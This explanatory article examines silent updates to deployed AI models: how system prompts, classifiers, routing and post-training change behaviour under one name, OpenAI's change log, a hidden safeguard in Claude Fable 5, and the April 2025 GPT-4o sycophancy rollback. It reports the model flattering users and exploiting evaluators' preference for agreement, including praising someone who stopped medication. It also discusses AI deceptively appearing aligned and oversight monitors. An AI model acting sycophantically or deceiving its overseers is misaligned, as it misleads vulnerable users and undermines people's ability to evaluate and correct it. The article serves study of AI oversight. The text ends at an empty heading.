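# Silent updates to deployed AI models and whether they count as scaling steps

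## What changes when a deployed model is updated

AI companies keep changing their models after release. ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently today than it did a month ago, even though the name on the screen is the same. Sometimes the company gives the changed model a new version name and publishes test results, sometimes it adds a line to its release notes, and sometimes it tells nobody. A silent update is a change that materially alters how a deployed system behaves and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date.

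The best-known case of an update going wrong is from April 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a version of its GPT-4o model that was markedly more sycophantic (eager to flatter and agree), then withdrew it within days. Such updates also matter for AI safety because one strategy for building very capable AI relies on advancing in small steps and testing the system at each one, and an update between two launches may be such a step.

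### Weights and the system layer

An assistant is built around a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Users interact with the weights only through a system layer built by the provider. This layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), safety classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), routing software that selects which model handles a request, tools such as web search, and a limit on how long the model may reason before it answers.

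The provider can change every one of these parts after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. Changes to the model itself include further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run). The paper includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the network processes, in the system layer. It treats differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the programming interface through which other firms' software calls the model, as a separate "surface" layer. The chatbot and the API may carry the same model name but run with different system prompts or classifiers.

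Changes to the system layer can take effect quickly because most do not require retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effects of the April update, and began restoring the earlier model the next day.

Anthropic says in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given Claude model identifier stay fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the probabilities the network computes) can change. It adds that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

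Updating a model without changing its name matters a good deal to some users. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in both models' image encoding, the step that turns a picture into input for the network, and kept their names the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports better results on visual tasks, including operating computers, and advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

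Providers also put oversight into the system layer. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable model. The monitor checks agent work (long tasks the model carries out with tools) for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made the monitor stricter or looser, customers would get a different service from the same weights.

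### Post-training

Developers produce the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of helping a user. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

OpenAI describes its post-training as having two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a broad set of prompts with ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to answer in the same way. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to each of a great many prompts, reward signals score those responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

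A reward signal is any rule, rating or model that gives an answer a score. OpenAI's signals concern whether an answer is correct and helpful, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. No single signal captures all of this, so developers combine several and choose how much each one counts. In the simplest scheme the total reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum:

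R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is the importance that the developers assign to it. (These *w*'s are settings of the training process. They are not the weights of the network.)

Changing the weights of the training signals can push a model towards flattery even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example with only two signals, accuracy and user approval, a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 0.8 of the total and approval for 0.2, the blunt answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order reverses when accuracy's weight falls below 0.625.

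OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI usually evaluates a model's actions during this kind of alignment training, checking them against a preference model (a model of which answers people prefer) or a written "spec" or "constitution". He considers the method very effective in the average case and a core part of how companies make assistants. He says it can also be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalizes to new ones. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

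Providers also usually use post-training to update an assistant that is already in service. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that each of its regular updates to the models in ChatGPT involves new post-training and often combines many minor adjustments that staff have tested separately. A provider can therefore change a model's behaviour without paying for a new pre-training run.

### Families, aliases and snapshots

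A model's name can refer to more than one set of weights. "GPT-5" is the name of a model family, whose members may differ from one another. The identifier `gpt-5-2025-08-07` refers to a snapshot, one fixed version that the identifier should always return. The identifier `gpt-5` is an alias, so an application that uses it gets whichever snapshot OpenAI currently assigns to it.

Providers routinely move aliases to new models. Google swaps the model behind a "latest" alias with every new release of that Gemini variety, and gives two weeks' notice by email. In documentation from October 2025, Anthropic said it typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. It recommended aliases for experiments and full version identifiers for products that need consistent behaviour.

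The format of an identifier does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that resolves to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format but is a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation and committed to releasing any updated version under a new identifier. The company calls it a common misconception that these dateless identifiers are aliases that can point to newer snapshots. Even Abraham and Bucknall list `claude-sonnet-4-6` among the aliases in one passage and treat Anthropic's 4.6 identifiers as fixed in another.

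People who use a chatbot get less information about which model version they are using than people who use the API. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven providers that operate both, and they found none that discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is running.

### Capability and disposition

An update can change a model's capabilities (what it can do at its best), its dispositions (what it tends to do, such as flatter users, refuse requests or accept correction), or both.

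Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan with a mistake in the revenue forecast. If the user asks it to check the sums and it finds the mistake, that is evidence of capability. Its disposition determines whether it mentions the mistake to a user who is plainly proud of the plan and has only asked for an opinion. An update could make the model much less likely to bring up bad news while leaving its arithmetic as good as before.

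The distinction matters for testing. Mathematics and coding problems have answers that an examiner can mark, and developers keep large sets of them. Dispositions appear in how a model responds when many responses are possible, and they may depend on the user's tone or the length of the conversation. In May 2025, OpenAI described a review process that covered both. Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and experienced staff talked to each new model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". For potentially frontier models, those near the limit of what AI can do, OpenAI also checked whether a release might enable severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. But it used its tests for hallucination (presenting invented claims as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

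A disposition can also hide a capability. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still have the knowledge, so a developer has to get past the refusal to measure that knowledge. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic reports some results on dangerous capabilities as the maximum across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards.

### System cards

Developers commonly publish a system card with a major launch. The card covers the tests the developer ran, what the model could do, how it behaved and which risks the developer looked for. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". According to Abraham and Bucknall, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is forty pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants of the model, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long and compares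 the model with earlier Opus generations. Regulators, researchers and companies that build products on these models increasingly use these results as evidence of how the models behave.

A system card reports results for the version of a model that the developer tested, under the conditions of the test. If the provider later applies new post-training, replaces a safety classifier or gives the model another tool, those results may no longer apply to the configuration people are using.

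### One critical try, and small steps

For most software this would be a question of quality control, but an argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* makes it a question about the safety of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, publishes an edited version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, and alignment means getting such a system to act as its makers intend.

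People usually solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working at some level of capability, because if developers run an unaligned system powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but once they run the more powerful ones, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Alignment therefore has to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He adds that weak systems may not show the problems of strong ones, such as deliberately looking more aligned than they are in order to deceive their programmers. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that with unlimited retries humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

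In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, he wrote, and can study deceptive behaviour in advance. He also saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, and expected developers to train their systems continuously as intelligence gradually increases. He agreed with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time, and the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

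OpenAI adopted a policy of gradual progress called iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from its use, and applies the lessons to the next one. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company proposed deploying less powerful versions of the technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

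OpenAI restated the policy two years later in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It explained that it had once thought of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, and had at first withheld its early model GPT-2 for that reason. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and held that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI promised incremental steps with continuous measurement and testing, before and after deployment, but cautioned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its history in this post. He thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

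By September 2026, OpenAI's emphasis had shifted towards restraint. Pachocki wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems, and that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed". He still wanted developers to proceed iteratively, using work on alignment and monitoring to build the safety case for each more capable system.

On the small-steps view, developers approach the dangerous level through a series of scaling steps. Each step is an increase in capability between two points at which they test the model and decide whether to continue. The steps should be small enough that each is a survivable test, meaning that people can notice a failure and correct it before it does irreversible harm. This view assumes that developers know when they have taken a step and that they test the model afterward. A major launch with a system card is an obvious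 occasion for testing, but an update made between launches, under the same model name, is much less obvious.

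## What counts as a silent update, and how often models change under one name

Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI changed its models' behavior on at least eleven dates without renaming the models. Its public logs have entries for nine of those dates. Whether any of these updates was silent depends on which of several definitions of "silent" one uses.

### The definition

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 paper defines a silent update in two ways. In the main text, an update is not silent if it comes with public documentation, versioning information or re-evaluation. In the table of terms used for scoring, an update is silent unless a disclosure links the change to a specific named version and an effective date. The definitions can give different results when a provider retrains a model, tests it in private and tells nobody. Read literally, the first would not class this update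 as silent, because the model was re-evaluated, even though no outsider could know about the test. The second would, and it fits the paper's purpose better, because Abraham and Bucknall are asking what outsiders can verify.

Under the stricter version, an update can count as silent even if the company announces it. For example, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT had a better sense of the user's local time, but it named no model and did not explain whether it had changed the weights, the system prompt or something else.

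Neither version sets a threshold for "materially". Abraham and Bucknall criticise AI regulations for the same omission and propose replacing such wording with numerical triggers, which they call illustrative. Without an agreed threshold, whether a small shift in tone counts as an update is a matter of judgement.

It can also be hard to tell which of the paper's three layers (model, system or surface) a provider has changed. When OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant's personality in January 2026, it said it was updating the system prompt. When it adjusted the same model's tone in February, it described only the result, which either new weights or a new prompt could have produced.

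The surface layer also covers swapping one model for another mid-session. From March 2026, for example, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the model menu.

### Announcement, name and evaluation

A "silent" update can mean one that the provider did not announce, one that kept the model's name, or one that nobody evaluated. These are separate questions, and the last has two parts, because a provider can evaluate a model internally without publishing anything. The table below shows the answers for seven changes, drawn from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and ChatGPT notes, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and the DeepSeek history in Abraham and Bucknall's paper.

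| Change | Layer | Announced? | New name? | Evaluation made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deepseek-chat` moves to DeepSeek V2.5, 2024 | Model | Yes | No | Abraham and Bucknall found no safety figures from DeepSeek |
| Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 10 January 2026 | System | In an entry dated 25 days later | No | None in the entry |
| New safeguard on AI development for Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | System | Yes | No | Revised description in the system card, no new test listed |
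| GPT-5.5 Instant Mini becomes a fallback model, 6 July 2026 | Model | Yes | Yes, but not in the menu | Internal testing, no figures |
| New version of GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat, 6 August 2026 | Model | Yes | No | One internal result and a system card |
| Better sense of local time, 21 August 2026 | Not stated | Yes, with no model named | No | None in the entry |
| Parallel agents for GPT-6 Pro, 16 October 2026 | Not stated | Yes | No | None in the entry |

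The last column shows only what each company chose to publish, so an empty result is not evidence that it skipped testing. For GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, for example, OpenAI wrote that the model had shown stronger personalisation and fewer factual problems in testing than the model it replaced. That statement shows that OpenAI ran a test, but not what the test measured or how large the improvement was.

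The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a provider can keep a model's name and still publish an evaluation. If users never see a model's new name, it does little to alert them to a change. In July 2026, people who used up their GPT-5.5 Instant allowance started getting a different fallback model, which was identified only in the release notes.

### OpenAI's record since October 2025

The next table lists the changes OpenAI logged for models whose names stayed the same. It leaves out new models, retirements, and ChatGPT changes that OpenAI did not connect with a particular model.

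| Date | Model | What OpenAI did | Date of the log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Trained it to recognise distress and respond more supportively | Same day |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Cut Standard and Light thinking time, and Extended by mistake | 4 February |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Edited the system prompt for a more conversational personality | Same day |
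| 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Cut Standard thinking time again, slightly | 4 February |
| 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Restored Extended thinking time | Same day |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Made its tone more measured and put key information first | Same day |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" | Same day |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Made answers easier to read and removed the canvas tool | Same day |
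| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Changed the version in Chat only | Same day |
| 25 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Fixed a bug in image encoding | Same day |
| 16 October 2026 | GPT-6 Pro | Made it faster, improved its tool use and added parallel agents | Same day |

That is roughly one change every five weeks, but the changes are unevenly spread. Five came between 10 January and 10 February 2026, all to GPT-5.2. On 22 January OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and nineteen days later it made the same model more measured, so someone who used it throughout those weeks encountered three different tones under one name.

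Most of the changes concerned style, but the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant was meant to improve how the model handled sensitive conversations. OpenAI's router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said that mental health experts guided the new training and that GPT-5 Instant then performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions. It therefore began sending those conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning.

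A single entry covers both new training and a new routing rule. If the claim of equal performance was wrong, people in distress would have been getting worse answers under the new rule than before. OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison in the entry.

ChatGPT users could choose among several levels of thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, including Light, Standard and Extended. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened Light and Standard because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, but it unintentionally shortened Extended as well. It shortened Standard a little further on 3 February and restored Extended the next day.

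All of this appears in one entry dated 4 February. The item for 10 January already mentions the repair, so OpenAI must have written at least that part of the item after the repair. People who chose Extended were accepting slower answers in exchange for more reasoning, but for 25 days the setting gave them less reasoning than before. OpenAI did not intend this part of the change, so it could not have announced it on the day, and a promise to announce every deliberate change would not have covered it.

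OpenAI said in the same entry that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time, using experiments to balance answer quality against speed. Such a change can affect how well a reasoning model handles hard problems, even though its weights stay the same.

OpenAI's version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released an improved model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the two ChatGPT products where it had introduced GPT-6 Sol a week earlier. On 16 October it let GPT-6 Pro divide a task among several agents working in parallel. This changed what users could ask the model to do, but OpenAI kept the name GPT-6 Pro.

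OpenAI also logged changes that it tied to no model version, and the table therefore omits them:

- On 26 June 2026 it introduced a new speech-to-text model for dictation, which it did not name and called a "behind-the-scenes update".
- On 7 August it announced that ChatGPT made better use of information in attached files.
- On 14 September it stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers automatically from quick answers to reasoning, except for safety purposes. A subscriber who had relied on the switch could now get a quick answer to a question that ChatGPT would previously have reasoned about.

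OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran*, the Malay edition of its product log, lists no further updates to a model under the same name between 10 and 16 November 2026. In the Filipino edition, *Mga note ng pag-release*, OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would retire ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice modes on 11 December. By contrast, it logged most changes to an existing model's behaviour on the day it began making them.

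### Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and changed it four weeks later. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an update for Plus and Pro subscribers that gave more focused answers, made fewer factual mistakes and offered a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". The update changed the model in Chat, the part of ChatGPT meant for conversation, but not in Work, an agent for longer tasks, or Codex, a software development tool.

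From 6 August, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two versions at once, and which one a subscriber used depended on where in ChatGPT they opened it. The versions differed, among other things, in how readily they disagreed, which safety researchers care about. A tester who found that GPT-5.6 Sol flattered its users would have to give the date and the part of ChatGPT so that others could tell which version it was.

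OpenAI reported that in an internal evaluation with financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave responses with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* noted that nobody had independently verified this figure.

The comparison is useful to subscribers who used to get quick answers from GPT-5.5 Instant. It doesn't measure how the August version of Sol differs from the July version, because it leaves out the July version. The reduction would still be 68% even if the July version had made fewer errors than the August version. OpenAI referred readers to a system card for safety training and evaluations, and mentioned new tests of how its models treat users under 18.

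The update was also easy to miss in the official record. OpenAI listed it in the ChatGPT release notes the day it came out, but in late August the *Model Release Notes* still had no entry for it, even though they had a later one dated 18 August.

It is also unclear from OpenAI's two entries on GPT-6 Sol whether the name refers to one version or two. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol in Work and Codex on 22 September and described the models there as separate from those in Chat. On 7 October, it brought GPT-6 Sol to Chat and wrote that the models in Work and Codex were not changing.

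### Ten releases behind `deepseek-chat`

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the identifier `deepseek-chat` in its API since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it pointed both `deepseek-chat` and a second identifier, `deepseek-coder`, to the new model.

DeepSeek kept the old identifiers for backward compatibility, so customers' existing software went on working without edits while the model behind it changed.

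DeepSeek documented the releases, so a customer who reads its notes can work out which version was running on a given date. These changes are therefore not silent in the strict sense, even though Abraham and Bucknall use them as their clearest example of a model changing while its name stays the same. If a research paper reports results for `deepseek-chat` without the test date, the results could be from any of ten releases.

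### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a safeguard in a technical document but hid its operation from the users it affected. Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to vetted partners, but different safeguards.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If they detect work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

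At launch Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage from the system card, which gives the building of pre-training pipelines and the design of AI chips as examples. For these requests Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would make Fable 5's own answers less effective, and the user would not be told. The card listed three possible methods:

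- modifying the prompt
- using steering vectors, which shift the network's internal activity while it computes an answer
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The system card was 319 pages long. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's launch announcement listed only the visible safeguards and assured users they would be told about every fallback.

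Many AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had apologized and decided to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the card to describe a safeguard that routes these requests to an Opus model.

The hidden safeguard was part of the launch, so it was not an update. Anthropic then publicly replaced it under the same model name, which was an update but not a silent one. The episode is still relevant to silent updates because it shows that a provider can lower the quality of selected answers in ways users would struggle to detect.

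Hiding such a mechanism could improve security. People who use software to search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard) learn from each attempt that the classifier blocks, but they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers this as a possible reason, but points out that Anthropic had not hidden its safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, where misuse would seem more dangerous.

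The same post argues that hiding the safeguard would stop users from reporting false alarms. It also warns that Anthropic could gradually extend the safeguard to more subjects. Users might notice worse answers, but they could not tell whether the cause was a wider safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality. Such an extension would be a fully silent update, and an early disclosure in a system card would not reveal it.

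Visible fallbacks also complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether answers given under Fable 5's name came from that model or a weaker one. Anthropic lists a 6 August 2026 update to the biology classifier, which may change how often the weaker model answers even though neither model has changed.

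### Changes that no log contains

A company's log can include only changes the company has noticed and decided to publish, and a logged update is not fully silent. Counting log entries therefore gives a minimum for how often models change, but no estimate of how many changes went unlogged.

A few unlogged changes became known later. OpenAI first mentioned one o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, in the log entry announcing its withdrawal. Extended thinking time for GPT-5.2 was below its previous level for more than three weeks before the log recorded the reduction. Goldman reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 about changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code, its programming tool, which they said made it perform worse. In each case, a visible fault, or at least a complaint, led to an explanation. An unlogged change that caused no trouble, or whose effects users attributed to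 chance, would be much less likely to become known.

The logs have gaps even for major events. As of late August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* included updates to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant but no entry for the launch of either model. The notes also record four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, but not when deployed models began to follow the new text. The August revision, for instance, clarified how an assistant should handle false premises. If OpenAI later trained a model to comply, users might see a change in its behaviour that they could not match to any entry.

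OpenAI dominates this record partly because it publishes so much. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight keep release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions. A provider that logged no such changes would appear never to have altered a model after release.

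## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. By its own count, OpenAI released five major updates to the model within a year of launching it in May 2024, mostly to change its personality and helpfulness. Outsiders know more about the April 2025 update than about most others because OpenAI explained a week later how it had trained, tested and approved it, and current and former employees have since told journalists more.

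### Timeline

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the update consisted of new weights and a revised system prompt.

Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when another user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. CNN (2025) described a more worrying exchange, in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

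OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI did not say what it had changed in the prompt. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, guessed that the company had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told users on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt a tool to make a model disagree gracefully and reliably, and that OpenAI was relying more on changes in training.

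OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees, reports that staff called the April version HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

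### How the changes combined

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI described a combination of causes. It had prepared several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff assessed it individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy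 in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal has a weight of 1 and gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. Developers then consider adding two more signals, each with a weight of 0.5:

- User ratings give the candid answer 0.40 and the flattering one 0.70.
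- A score for how well the answer fits what the model remembers about the user gives the candid answer 0.50 and the flattering one 0.80.

| Signals in the total | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Primary and user ratings | 1.00 | 0.95 | Candid |
| Primary and memory fit | 1.05 | 1.00 | Candid |
| All three | 1.25 | 1.35 | Flattering |

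The candid answer starts with a lead of 0.20, and each new signal takes 0.15 off it. With either signal alone the candid answer still wins, so a developer who tests the additions separately could approve them both. Together they take off 0.30, and the flattering answer wins. In general, if the candid answer leads by *D* on the primary signal, and each added signal *i* has weight *wᵢ* and favours the flattering answer by *dᵢ*, the order reverses when

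w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > D

In the example, the primary signal is unchanged, but its share of the total weight has fallen from 100% to 50%. Reinforcement learning would then make flattering answers more likely wherever the ranking of answers had reversed.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes a description of sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". In April 2025 the evaluators included ordinary ChatGPT users, and the model exploited their liking for agreement.

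OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no weights or scores that would let others check it. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. If that was the whole cause, testing the feedback signal alone might have exposed the problem, but if the combination of changes was the cause, only a test of the finished model could have exposed it.

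OpenAI tested the finished model before launch, so the interaction between the changes does not explain why the update passed review, though it may explain why GPT-4o became sycophantic.

### What each review stage showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

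OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. A test for malicious use would not flag a model that praises a bad business plan, because the user means no harm and the answer contains nothing forbidden. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. HH was in that group, so it had done well on OpenAI's safety tests.

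The next stage was A/B testing, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users of the old one. HH stood out because, according to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

These tests were not independent of the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for the kind of answers that earn a thumbs-up and also used thumbs-up ratings as one measure in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval could be expected to score well on that measure whether or not its answers deserved it. Daily return visits have a similar weakness, since people may come back for advice or for praise.

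The strongest warning came from the hands-on testing, or "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a stronger account. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH seemed off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

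Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not list it as a formal finding. In that case, the people who approved the launch may have seen a warning that understated the team's concern.

None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

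OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and its testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The update had gone through several kinds of review, but none of the formal tests measured what went wrong.

A sycophancy test might not have settled the matter either. Steven Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, drew on his past work at OpenAI to ask what such tests would have shown if the company had run them. One difficulty is that sycophancy takes several forms. *Syco-bench*, a benchmark that the developer Tim Duffy had created by the time of the rollback, tests four of them:

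- siding with the user against a friend in an argument
- shifting position to match the user's
- favouring an idea because the user claims it as their own
- playing along with delusional statements

Duffy found that models' scores on the four tests were only weakly related. He suggests that each test may measure a separate aspect of sycophancy, or that some do not measure it well. If the aspects are separate, a model could pass one test and badly fail another.

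### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI said on 2 May that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. However, Altman had written on X on 25 April that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". OpenAI's model release notes also have an entry for that day, which mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that were supposed to make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The entry ends with the hope that users will agree, so OpenAI presumably wrote it before the complaints.

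This makes the update a borderline case of a silent update. The entry gave a date and the name GPT-4o, but no identifier to distinguish the new version from the previous one. Readers also learned little from it about what to look out for. A user who read that the model had become more proactive would hardly have expected it to applaud the decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

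The company had struggled to describe its updates before. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences in detail was still a research problem.

### Outside measurements

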